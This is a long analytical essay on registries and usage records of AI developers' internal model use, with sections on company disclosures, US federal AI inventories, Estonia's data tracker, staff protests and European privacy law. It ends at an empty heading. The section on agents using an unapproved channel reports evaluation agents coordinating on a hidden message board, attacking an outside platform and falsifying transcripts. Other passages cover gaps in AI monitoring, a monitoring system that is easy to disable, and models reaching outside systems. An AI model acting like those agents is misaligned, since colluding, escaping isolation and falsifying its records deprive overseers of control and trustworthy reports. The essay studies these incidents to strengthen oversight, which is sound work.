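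Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the company regularly saves copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can run a checkpoint much like the finished model. They also fine-tune models, which means training them a little further for a particular purpose. If 50 researchers each make two fine-tuned variants a week, they produce 5,000 in a 50-week working year. Most would be used in one test and never again, and a registry that listed them all would be too long for anyone to read.

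Leaving out every unfinished version would be a mistake too. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic has disclosed. A registry that listed only the finished model would have omitted that version. A company could keep one entry for each base model and add another whenever someone weakens a variant's safeguards or people outside the team that made it start using it. Someone would still have to notice when a variant spread to other teams.

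Agents complicate the list of users. If an engineer starts one agent, which starts ten others, and each of those starts ten more, the engineer is responsible for 111 agents using the model. To show both who started the agents and how many there are, the system needs to record the engineer's name with each agent and count them all.

Shared accounts can also hide who used a model. Automated jobs often run under an account that belongs to a whole team. Suppose the two people in the chief executive's office had used the guardrail-free model through the safety testers' account. Their 240 GPU-hours would have been recorded under the testers' name. The testers would have appeared responsible for 90 per cent of the use, and nobody looking at that figure would have had a reason to ask about the chief executive's office.

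Usage records may also miss models that people run directly from the weights. Most staff reach a model through an interface that can log every request, but someone with a copy of the weights may be able to run it on another machine with software that logs nothing. The few researchers with this kind of access are probably also the ones who could remove a model's refusals, so the most poorly recorded use may involve the models with the fewest restrictions.

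### What developers say they record

In 2025 it was hard to tell whether developers kept such records at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed companies' public statements for *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) and concluded that their internal use of AI was largely unmonitored. He advised readers to assume that a company couldn't see all the ways it used its own models unless it specifically said otherwise. At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, search the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on anything worrying. Public statements are limited evidence, because a company that keeps good logs but never mentions them looks the same from outside as one that keeps none.

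The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked the companies directly in a survey from November 2025. Its table of answers has columns for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One question offered a list of safeguards for broad internal use and asked companies to select all that they required:

| Safeguard | Companies that selected it |
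|---|---|
| Giving staff guardrail-free models only for a research need and a limited time | 2 |
| Filters against misuse while the model is running | 1 |
| Logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days | 1 |
| Analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity | 0 |
| Live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs | 0 |

These numbers probably understate what the companies were doing. One company selected no safeguards, replying that they depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. OpenAI referred to its published framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, and said it had no such models. Still, only one company told a sympathetic questioner that it logged everything, and another said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments. The survey did not cover whether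 employees could see any of the records.

OpenAI has disclosed much more since then, mostly because of things that went wrong. In July 2026 it reported that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sessions, along with more visibility and control for users. A month later it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". (Inference means running a model to get answers from it.)

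By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the coverage was much wider. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During internal deployment, when staff use the model for ordinary work, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and other internal systems. OpenAI monitors all inference by frontier models at this stage.

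A registry could draw on Control Room, which OpenAI built to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects "every research inference workload", including model training, evaluation and data processing. Whenever a job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If someone orders the job to stop, the software starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds. It also refuses requests if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that this protection against breakdowns and tampering covers all frontier research jobs and that OpenAI is extending it to others.

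A system that tracks every job and checks each one for permission already provides much of what a usage record needs. OpenAI would still need to attach a person's name and a stated purpose to each job, including jobs started by agents, and cover ordinary staff use as well as research. The check should also be harder to forget than a stop function that each researcher has to add to their own program. But someone could presumably avoid it by running a copy of the weights with different software.

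Anthropic's monitoring also began with a narrow part of its internal use. In a pilot risk report in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) described automatic, after-the-fact monitoring of staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to figures from the August 2026 risk report, reproduced by the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), monitors checked everything that common types of agent wrote in extended-thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. They also checked a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.02 per cent of the traffic that fitted no other category, and passed about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that the system was easy to disable and did not cover all agent use, though it now monitors most of that use.

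These percentages concern monitoring, in which a person or another model examines an exchange. A company can log an exchange that nobody ever examines, and a usage record needs only that log, or even just the name, time and computing power from it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, whereas recording a few lines of text about each job adds almost none. A company can therefore record every job even if it lacks the resources to monitor them all.

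Anthropic has published something close to the top layer of a registry. An appendix to its February 2026 risk report contains what Anthropic describes as a list of all Claude models, sorted by release date. In August it also disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, which *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, reported it had no plans to ship. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But the August report, published on the 14th, only covered the period to 15 July, so it left out any model that entered use in the following month. Staff would need something closer to a live list.

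Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, also requires the company to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The trust can request an outside review of the risk reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers. This gives people outside management a way to question an omission if the reviewers find it.

The August report also showed how a whole group of users can go unnoticed. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and give feedback. The Next Web reports that the company ran 133 million of these exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. One setting had disabled both the filters and their record of suspicious requests, so no one was alerted. Anthropic had kept the conversations, and a later search found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. But the February risk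 report had not covered the roughly 50,000 people involved. A registry would have omitted them too if its compilers had counted only employees as "internal users".

Even complete logs are of little use if a search misses the important part. Anthropic used an AI agent to search its transcripts for cybersecurity incidents, and the agent overlooked a set from models that had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Because the incident was about seven months old by then, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days, the minimum period in the Future of Life Institute's question, would no longer have had the transcripts.

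No frontier developer appears to have announced that it shows its usage records to staff in general. OpenAI comes closest to giving ordinary employees a role. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements. But employees can propose only incidents they already know about.

### Agents that used a channel nobody had approved

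In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, where they were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

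A carefully kept registry could have listed the models involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The usage record could have named the people who started the evaluation and given "cybersecurity testing" as the purpose. All of this would have been accurate, but a colleague reading it would have learned nothing about the message board or the attack. The agents had found this use of the models themselves, so no person had chosen it or entered it in the record.

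Tracing each agent to a person would not have been enough either, because the agents gave one another work. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, METR found nine that had at some point received assignments originating with one coordinating agent. A usage record would have correctly identified who launched each of the nine, but it would have needed a second column to show whose instructions the agent was following. OpenAI could have filled in that column only after discovering the message board.

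The agents had also tampered with the evidence. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated (roughly 90 out of 1,300). A small fraction of the related activity was missing from the data. OpenAI had supplied a fuller set after METR pointed out that an earlier one was incomplete. There was still far too much text for three people to read, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

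This is strong evidence that records can miss AI users, but a hacking test in which many agents tried to cheat is an unusually bad case. Some of the tasks were impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to pass. An agent that fixes bugs in ordinary code has less reason to deceive anyone. OpenAI has also tightened its controls since July. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected within 15 minutes in September that a research agent had reached an outside service, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the job took about another two and a half hours.

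A registry should take as much of its data as possible from systems that agents can't edit. An agent may be able to alter its own account of what it did, but it should have no way to change the count of processor hours or the list of network connections. These measurements provide less evidence of the agent's intentions than a transcript does, but they are harder to fake.

### The federal government's list of AI uses

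The US government already runs a registry where federal agencies list their current and planned uses of AI. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a review of the entries for the 2022 fiscal year. Twenty agencies had reported more than 1,200 uses. Only five gave comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate data. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

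Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) mentions incomplete fields, duplicates and inaccurate listings in US agencies' AI inventories. Some entries didn't state whether a system was in development or in use. According to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*, agencies blamed staff errors, different readings of the instructions and expected changes in a project's stage. None of these explanations requires that anyone hid anything. Three other agencies that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at submitted no inventories because they had reported no uses of AI.

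The finding about the 15 agencies is less serious than it sounds, because a blank field in an otherwise accurate entry does little harm. An unlisted use is a more serious problem, and the count of five good inventories and 15 flawed ones provides little evidence about it, because GAO was assessing information about the uses that agencies had reported. An auditor can find a blank field by reading the inventory, but finding an unlisted use requires checking what the agency's computers are doing.

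In later rounds, agencies were asked for more information, including whether a use could affect people's safety or rights. GAO later drew on 11 of the inventories in a study of generative AI, which suggests that their quality had improved somewhat, though it doesn't show how many entries were still wrong or missing. The Department of Defense remained exempt. Such an exemption may be justified on security grounds, but it removes some of the uses that outsiders would most want to know about, much as an exemption for "confidential strategy" would at an AI company.

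Keeping complete records is harder for a frontier developer than for a federal agency in one respect, because the developer's models change daily, while a tax agency may use the same fraud detector for years. But federal inventories depend on officials in many offices filling in forms, whereas a developer runs most of its models on computers that it controls or rents in bulk. Software could therefore create an entry automatically the first time a model answered a request, leaving a person to add the purpose. This would prevent many of the errors that GAO found, though people could still disagree about what counts as a separate model, as the agencies did about what counts as AI.

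### Checks that would expose gaps

An auditor could compare the registry with the computing bill. Every model needs processors to run on, so the hours in the usage records, plus the hours when processors were idle or under repair, should add up to the total available. Cloud providers' invoices are especially helpful because nobody inside the company writes them. The invented developer might have 10,000 processors, which gives the following figures for a 30-day month:

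| | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded use | 6,900,000 | 95.8% |
| Idle or under repair | 250,000 | 3.5% |
| Unexplained | 50,000 | 0.7% |
| Total available | 7,200,000 | 100% |

The gap of 0.7 per cent, though perhaps small by accounting standards, amounts to 50,000 hours, about 83 times the guardrail-free model's entire use in the earlier example. The chief executive's office used that model for only 240 hours, or 0.003 per cent of the total, so use on that scale could easily be hidden in the gap. The comparison works much better for large projects. If a leader diverted 1 per cent of the company's computing power to a secret project, as in Davidson's example, the missing 72,000 hours would more than double the gap. But if somebody recorded those hours under a false purpose, they would no longer be part of the gap.

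For small uses, the auditor could instead list every file of model weights in the company's storage, look up who had opened or copied each one, and ask for the matching registry entries. Running a private copy of a model without guardrails takes little computing power, but making the copy requires reading the weights. This check would also catch people who run models outside the logged interface, as long as the storage system keeps its own record of access and the copy came from there.

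Comparing two independent lists also gives an estimate of how many models are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the registry lists 40 models, and an auditor who searches the company's computers finds 30, of which 24 are in the registry. The registry then contains 80 per cent of the auditor's models. If it contains the same share of all models, the true total is 40 divided by 0.8, or 50. The two lists together contain 46 different models, so about four are probably missing from both. The estimate assumes that a model missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. A model that someone was hiding would probably be missing from both, so the real number of missing models could be higher.

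The company could also test the registry by having a security team, with the board's permission, start a harmless model without registering it and see how long anyone took to notice. Staff would learn more about the quality of the registry from ten such tests a year than from a promise that it was complete. OpenAI already tests its containment in a similar way, by having its strongest models continually try to break out.

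An easier check would be to let engineers see the list. Someone who uses a variant every day would notice if it were missing, and a button for reporting missing models would be easy to add. An oversight board whose members never use the models couldn't catch omissions this way. This check works only for models that honest employees know about, so it would help more with forgotten variants than with secret ones.

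No frontier developer has published the results of such a comparison, so nobody outside the companies can say whether a complete registry is achievable. An auditor could largely settle the question by choosing 300 running jobs at random, on several unannounced dates, from processor records that the registry's staff don't control. If all 300 appeared correctly in the usage records, the auditor could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of jobs were missing. The auditor would also have to trace every copy of a guardrail-free model, because a small group might need less than 1 per cent of jobs to do everything it wanted. If the auditor kept finding unlisted jobs after the company had tried to fix the problem, employees could still use the registry to ask about the models it listed, but they couldn't take a missing entry as evidence that a model didn't exist.

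## Whether employees would read the records and act on them

Even a complete registry is useful only if an employee opens it, recognises misuse and acts effectively. The earlier calculation gave each person who could see the record a 2 per cent chance of noticing a suspicious pattern and speaking up. That figure would be right if, for example, one in five looked at the record at the relevant time, a quarter of those recognised the problem, and 40 per cent of those spoke up. If only one in fifty looked, the chance that at least one of 100 employees spoke up would fall from 87 to 18 per cent.

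Whether employees read the records depends mostly on how much effort it takes and whether they are reminded. The records have to be current and easy to find, and it would help to notify staff of important changes, such as an access list shrinking to a few people.

To recognise misuse, employees need to know what normal use looks like. An entry showing 240 GPU-hours for the chief executive's office means little to a reader who doesn't know that two people used them, or that the average safety tester uses 37.5. Entries should therefore show normal use alongside the unusual figure, give the purpose in plain words and state whether a person or an automated job was responsible.

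An employee who wants to act needs something to show other people, such as a dated copy of the entry that executives can't alter. They also need the name of someone who has to answer questions about it. Legal protection matters too, though SB 53 mainly protects safety staff. One attentive employee is enough to read the records and notice a problem, because that person can tell everyone else, but changing an executive's mind may take hundreds of employees.

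### Estonia's data tracker

No AI company has published figures on how many of its staff would open such a record, but some governments have let people see who has opened their own files. Since 2017, Estonians have been able to log in to a state website and use a data tracker. It shows who has accessed their data in government registers, when and for what purpose (Plantera, *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*). The tracker covers a database only if the database's owner has built a connection to it, according to *Data tracker*, a page from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA).

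There seems to be no published count of the tracker's users. Officials who answer questions about the population register received 64 questions about tracker entries in 2023, in a country of roughly 1.4 million people. That is a poor measure of use, because people who understand the entries have no reason to ask about them.

Estonia has learned more about what makes an entry understandable. RIA's *Soovitusi Andmejälgija rakendamiseks* (2022), a set of recommendations for database owners, concludes from limited data that people mostly want to know who used their data and why. Vaguer descriptions are less useful to them. The recommendations also advise marking automated queries so that people can tell them apart from queries by a particular person.

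ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes how automated queries can confuse people, who might see that a doctor had accessed their data although they hadn't had an appointment for some time. The tracker's confusing entries helped reveal that many institutions' systems were making broader queries than they should have, and so passing on personal data illegally. An AI company's registry might similarly be more useful for exposing careless access than for exposing plots.

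*Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a student project outline from the University of Tartu, suggests that the tracker may not show which data someone requested, which employee requested it or why. An AI company's usage record with the same gaps would give a colleague little more than a department and a date.

People also have to remember to check. The goal of a thesis from the same university, *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*, was to build a mobile app that alerts people to new entries in the access logs. An AI company could also send alerts, but it would have to choose carefully which events trigger them. In the earlier example, 50 researchers produced 5,000 model variants a year. One alert per variant would mean about 20 every working day, and most employees would probably turn them off within a week.

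### The American "access report"

In May 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed giving patients a right to an "access report" on their electronic health records. The report would have listed everyone who had opened the records in the previous three years, with the date and time, and named individual staff members where the system held their names. Hospitals would not have had to say why someone opened the records, which is one of the two things Estonians most want to know.

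Demand looked low. Patients already had a narrower right, dating from 2003, to a list of certain disclosures of their health information. Many hospitals and clinics told the department they had received very few requests for this list, and some had received none. But the list left out routine use for treatment, payment and running the hospital, so a patient who suspected an employee of snooping had little reason to ask for it.

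Hospitals objected mainly to the burden. Their access logs were spread across many computer systems, and a single hospital stay could generate a very long report, most of it showing staff doing routine work. They also feared for their staff, since an angry patient could learn a nurse's name from the report and harass them. In 2013 a federal advisory panel recommended against the access report, preferring that hospitals investigate when a patient suspected improper access. The department said in 2018 that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

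The burden should be smaller at an AI company that already routes most model use through a few logged systems. The company could also reduce the danger to staff by showing departments or job titles instead of names. The panel's alternative would work less well there, because people have to suspect something before they ask for an investigation. A patient may know that a former partner works at the hospital, but an engineer who has never heard of the guardrail-free model has no reason to ask who is using it.

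### Checking on other people

The comparison is unreliable because patients and Estonian citizens check their own files, whereas AI company staff would mostly be checking other people's use of a model. Interest could be even lower than in Estonia, since an engineer may not care what another team did with a model as a patient cares who read their notes. Staff could also find it harder to recognise a problem, because an engineer doesn't know what the security team was supposed to be doing in March, while a patient knows whether they saw a doctor that month.

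In another respect the company has an advantage, because everyone there can read the same record. An Estonian who never checks the tracker can't rely on a neighbour to do it. At a company of 3,000, it might be enough for 1 per cent of employees to read the record regularly. If each of those 30 people had a 10 per cent chance of recognising a given problem and speaking up, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one did so would be 96 per cent. A few regular readers could make the scheme work even if everyone else ignored it, as long as the company didn't identify and transfer them.

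Staff could also check their own entries, as Estonians do. Suppose again that the chief executive's office had hidden its use behind the safety testers' shared account. If the testers received a monthly total of the use recorded under their account, they would see far more than they remembered. They would be well placed to recognise the problem and would have a personal reason to complain, since otherwise they would get the blame.

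### What staff did in 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition launched on 28 July. It asked the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) lists employees of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes the petition's opening, which mentions that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

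Staff may have known more about this from their own work, but much of it was public. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Both companies endorsed the petition. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to the White House about building the necessary tools. It is hard to tell how much the petition added to what Altman already wanted. The petition is also weak evidence that staff would confront their own leaders, because an employee risks little by signing a letter that the employer supports.

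Google's employees had much less support from management when they opposed the Pentagon contract. They knew from press reports about the Pentagon's demands and Google's talks before the signing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes collecting about 250 signatures within a day or two for a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Dean later signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google wouldn't agree to "all lawful use" of its models.

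In late April, while Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon, hundreds of employees wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse classified military AI work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military was using the technology on classified work (The Decoder, *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on the day Bloomberg reported the letter (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

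Google employees learned of the company's Pentagon deal from news stories shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in a routine internal newsletter, which supported the "lawful use" of AI but did not mention a deal. The employees won no binding concession. Google did leave a Pentagon competition to build drone swarms that same morning, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, but Turner attributes the withdrawal to an internal ethics review.

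A week later, the letter had about 1,000 signatures. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind researcher who said many staff still didn't know about the contract and some hadn't heard of the letter. A similar revolt in 2018 led Google to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. In 2024 the company fired more than two dozen employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

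The contrast between 2018 and 2026 suggests that information is not enough when employees have lost leverage. Employees who can read a registry but have nowhere to discuss it may each conclude that nobody else is worried. But many Google employees in 2026 also couldn't object because they didn't know there was anything to object to.

OpenAI's experience somewhat supports the idea that openness makes protest more effective. It publicly announced its own Pentagon deal in February, and Nolan reports that staff dissent, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation followed. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycotts may have mattered more than the staff's protest, so this doesn't show that an internal record would have had the same effect.

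DeepMind's senior policy staff never evaluated Turner's own proposal, which would have routinely given employees some information. A review body would have advised on contracts, and a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed any decision to overrule that body. A short report is easier to read than a usage record, but employees could have waited almost a year to learn of such a decision.

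### From a resignation to a right to warn

Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work. One of them, Sofia Liguori, joined in 2023 and became uneasy as she learned about Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. She left about six months later. Other staff had left or were preparing to, according to a BBC report cited in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). None of this is known to have changed the contract.

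Liguori's departure had more effect on a different issue, the limits on what employees can say publicly. IBTimes UK reported that she published her employment agreement, including the lifelong ban on criticism, and that the two resignations prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) describes the result as a demand for a right to warn the public. Staff wanted Google to change existing contracts as well as those of new hires.

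Google said that it didn't enforce such restrictions against former employees. An employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) argued for removing the clause anyway because, even if it was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Steinhorn credits Liguori's public campaign with the company's later willingness to amend the old contracts.

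This dispute is the best evidence from 2026 about whether people look at what is available to them. The clause was in contracts the employees had signed, but many of them checked only when a colleague's resignation prompted them to. They then easily recognised the problem, because the wording was short and applied to them personally. Their demand was also easy for Google to meet. A usage record would be longer, harder to interpret and mostly about other people, so if a registry relied on employees to read it out of curiosity, few probably would until something had gone wrong.

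### Whether staff need a registry to find out

Supporters of a registry can point out that hundreds of employees acted when they learned of something they opposed, and a few resigned. Sceptics can reply that those employees learned about it all without a registry, from the press, public statements and their own contracts. AI company staff also talk to each other. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI evidently know enough about their companies' strongest unreleased models to doubt that anyone can release them safely.

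The sceptics are probably right about major contracts. A deal with the Pentagon involves two large organisations, either of which may leak it, and journalists look for such stories. But two people using a guardrail-free model in the chief executive's office have no customer or counterparty who might talk. The cases from 2026 are also a biased sample, because staff couldn't protest against things they never learned of, and reporters then had no protest to cover. These cases are decent evidence that staff will act on what they know, but almost no evidence of how much happens without their knowledge.

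A company could test whether employees already know which models are in use internally by giving them a list of 20 model names, half of them invented, and asking which ones they believed were in use. Suppose 85 per cent recognised the main research model, 10 per cent recognised the guardrail-free model and 8 per cent claimed to recognise the invented names. Word of mouth would be enough for the first model, but hardly anyone would know about the second. If most employees recognised every real model and could say roughly who used it, a registry would add little.

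Testing whether employees would act on the records requires an exercise. With the board's permission, an executive could run harmless jobs on a restricted model, far more of them than their role would explain. Only one of the company's offices would have access to the registry. The company could record how long it took for someone in each office to ask about the jobs, and how that person had found out. Ten such exercises would show fairly well whether the registry gave staff an earlier warning than gossip, provided that employees in different offices didn't tell each other about the jobs.

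The company could also use the results to identify which step had failed. It could count page views to see whether anyone had looked, and survey employees anonymously afterwards to learn whether readers had thought the jobs suspicious. If hardly anyone had opened the registry, the company could improve its alerts. If dozens had found the jobs suspicious but nobody had asked about them, more detail in the entries would not help, and the company would need to find out what its employees were afraid of.

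## What the records cost staff in privacy

Employees may be afraid of the record itself, because a usage record that lets engineers see how much the chief executive's office uses a model also lets the chief executive see how much each of them uses it. Staff have already lost some of this privacy, since developers log and monitor a good deal of internal use for safety reasons, and managers can presumably look up what a particular person did. Opening the records would let colleagues see this too. It would probably also make the logs more personal, because every job would need a person's name attached.

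### What each layer exposes

The registry exposes very little about individuals, unless a model has only one or two users or its purpose identifies somebody's project.

Colleagues can see from the access list whom the company trusts with a dangerous model. Changes to the list are more revealing. If a safety tester's name disappears in March, colleagues may suspect, perhaps wrongly, a disciplinary case, a failed security check or a long illness.

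A usage record with exact times is close to a timesheet. It could show that one engineer never starts a job after three o'clock, that another stops every Friday at sunset, or that a third is away every Tuesday afternoon for two months. Colleagues could draw conclusions about childcare, religion or medical treatment. Agents make working hours harder to infer, since a job may run at 3 a.m. while its owner sleeps, but the record would still show when the owner started it. Managers could also rank people by GPU-hours, which would be a poor measure of their work.

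The conversation log can contain personal information, because people who have a model open all day ask it about things like a rash, a visa problem or how to word a resignation letter. They also type in details about other people, such as a colleague's illness, and those people never agreed to appear in the log.

Much of this material would be in the logs of ordinary assistants. Someone worried about chest pain has no reason to ask the guardrail-free model, which only 14 people can use. A company could therefore open the usage records of restricted models to staff and keep those of its everyday assistants closed. Staff would not see some important work, such as commercial models writing training code, but the company would avoid exposing most of what people want to keep private.

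### How a list of readers could expose a whistleblower

Software that displays the registry can also record who opened it. Suppose a newspaper reports that the chief executive's office accounts for 40 per cent of the use of a model without guardrails. Three thousand employees could have read that entry, but the log shows that only 30 opened the registry that month and only six opened the entry. Two of the six work in the chief executive's office, which leaves four suspects. If the article also mentions a second model that only one of the four had looked up, the company can single out that person, perhaps wrongly, because the source could have heard about the entry from a colleague.

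The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news stories about the company to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. The report relies on one source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught a leaker this way. A registry would make such a search easier because it could record the name and date each time someone reads it.

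Employees who understand this may decide not to read the records. That would damage the scheme even if no company punished a reader, because the scheme depends on a few dozen people reading regularly. An employee who asks an internal model whether something they saw is illegal, or asks it to help draft a complaint, takes a similar risk. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but that anonymity is of little use if the draft is in the conversation log under the employee's name.

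The company could protect readers' privacy by not recording who opens the registry, but it would then find it harder to notice a spy copying all of it. Logs can also help later, as when Google's old logs revealed Linwei Ding's earlier uploads. It might be better to send every employee the same monthly summary, so that having seen it doesn't single anyone out, and to log readers only for the more detailed layers. An outside body could hold that log and release names only after a suspected intrusion. The company could still count page views without recording names.

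The summaries would have to be identical, though. If one employee's copy gave the figure as 239 hours and another's as 241, the developer could identify a newspaper's source from the number it printed. Staff could guard against this by comparing copies.

### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to records about identifiable staff in the EU, and Britain has kept a very similar law. Either law would limit what a developer records and how it uses those records.

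The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to decide why it is collecting personal data when it collects them, and not to use them later for an incompatible purpose. A developer that collects usage records to detect misuse of dangerous models would struggle to justify using them in performance reviews. The same principle could protect readers. If the stated purpose of the reader log is to detect intrusions, the developer would find it hard to defend using the log to find out who complained to a regulator.

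Data minimisation means data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. If monthly totals are enough to reveal exclusive access, the company has to explain why colleagues should also see the minute each person started work. Conversation logs can contain health information, which has extra protection, so opening them to all staff is very difficult to justify.

Executives have these rights too. If the company relies on its own legitimate interests as the legal basis for the record, the two people in the chief executive's office could object to its use, and the company would need compelling grounds to continue. Preventing misuse of a model that will help with an attack seems compelling, but it is less clear that this requires showing the names to all 3,000 employees.

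The best-known European ruling on monitoring at work concerns a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer recorded his Yahoo Messenger communications for just over a week in July 2007. When he said that he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, and then dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to respect for private life and correspondence by eleven votes to six (*Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017). According to the Council of Europe's summary, the Romanian courts had failed, among other things, to establish whether he had received notice that the company might monitor his messages.

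The judgment still allows monitoring, but the European Court of Human Rights told national courts to consider six things: whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the employer did with the results, and what safeguards the employee had. To judge how far the monitoring went, courts should distinguish the flow of communications from their content, which requires a weightier justification to read, and consider how many people could see the results.

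The distinction between the flow of communications and their content roughly matches the one between usage records and conversation logs, so the ruling supports treating these records and logs differently. Its point about the number of readers is a reason to prefer five elected representatives to 3,000 colleagues as readers. Bărbulescu also told the judges that all his colleagues had been able to see the transcript because the office had only one printer. The government replied that only a three-member disciplinary board had seen it, and the judges found too little evidence for his claim. Courts may not treat a question to a model as correspondence, but a question about one's health is clearly part of private life.

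A Finnish case concerned the privacy of staff who read other people's records. In 2014 an employee of a bank, Pankki S, who was also its customer, learned that other staff had looked at his customer data several times. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had done it, when and why. The bank explained that its auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, but refused to name anyone. In *Case C-579/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice largely agreed with the bank. It held that a person has a right to learn the dates and purposes of such look-ups, but normally not the names of employees who acted on the company's instructions, because a log of their actions is their personal data too. The person may be entitled to the names if they are essential for exercising his or her data protection rights, but the employees' own rights still count.

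If the two people in the chief executive's office asked who had been reading their usage entries, under this ruling they would get dates and reasons but normally no names. This gives some protection to colleagues who use the registry. The ruling doesn't settle the case of an engineer who reads the record out of curiosity, and so may not be acting on the company's instructions. The protection also applies only to formal requests, which a chief executive who can open the reader log directly doesn't need to make.

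A tester who suspects the company has searched the reader log for their name could use the same right to ask when and why. But the right covers only a person's own data, so an engineer could not use it to find out how much the chief executive's office uses a model.

### The German works council's veto

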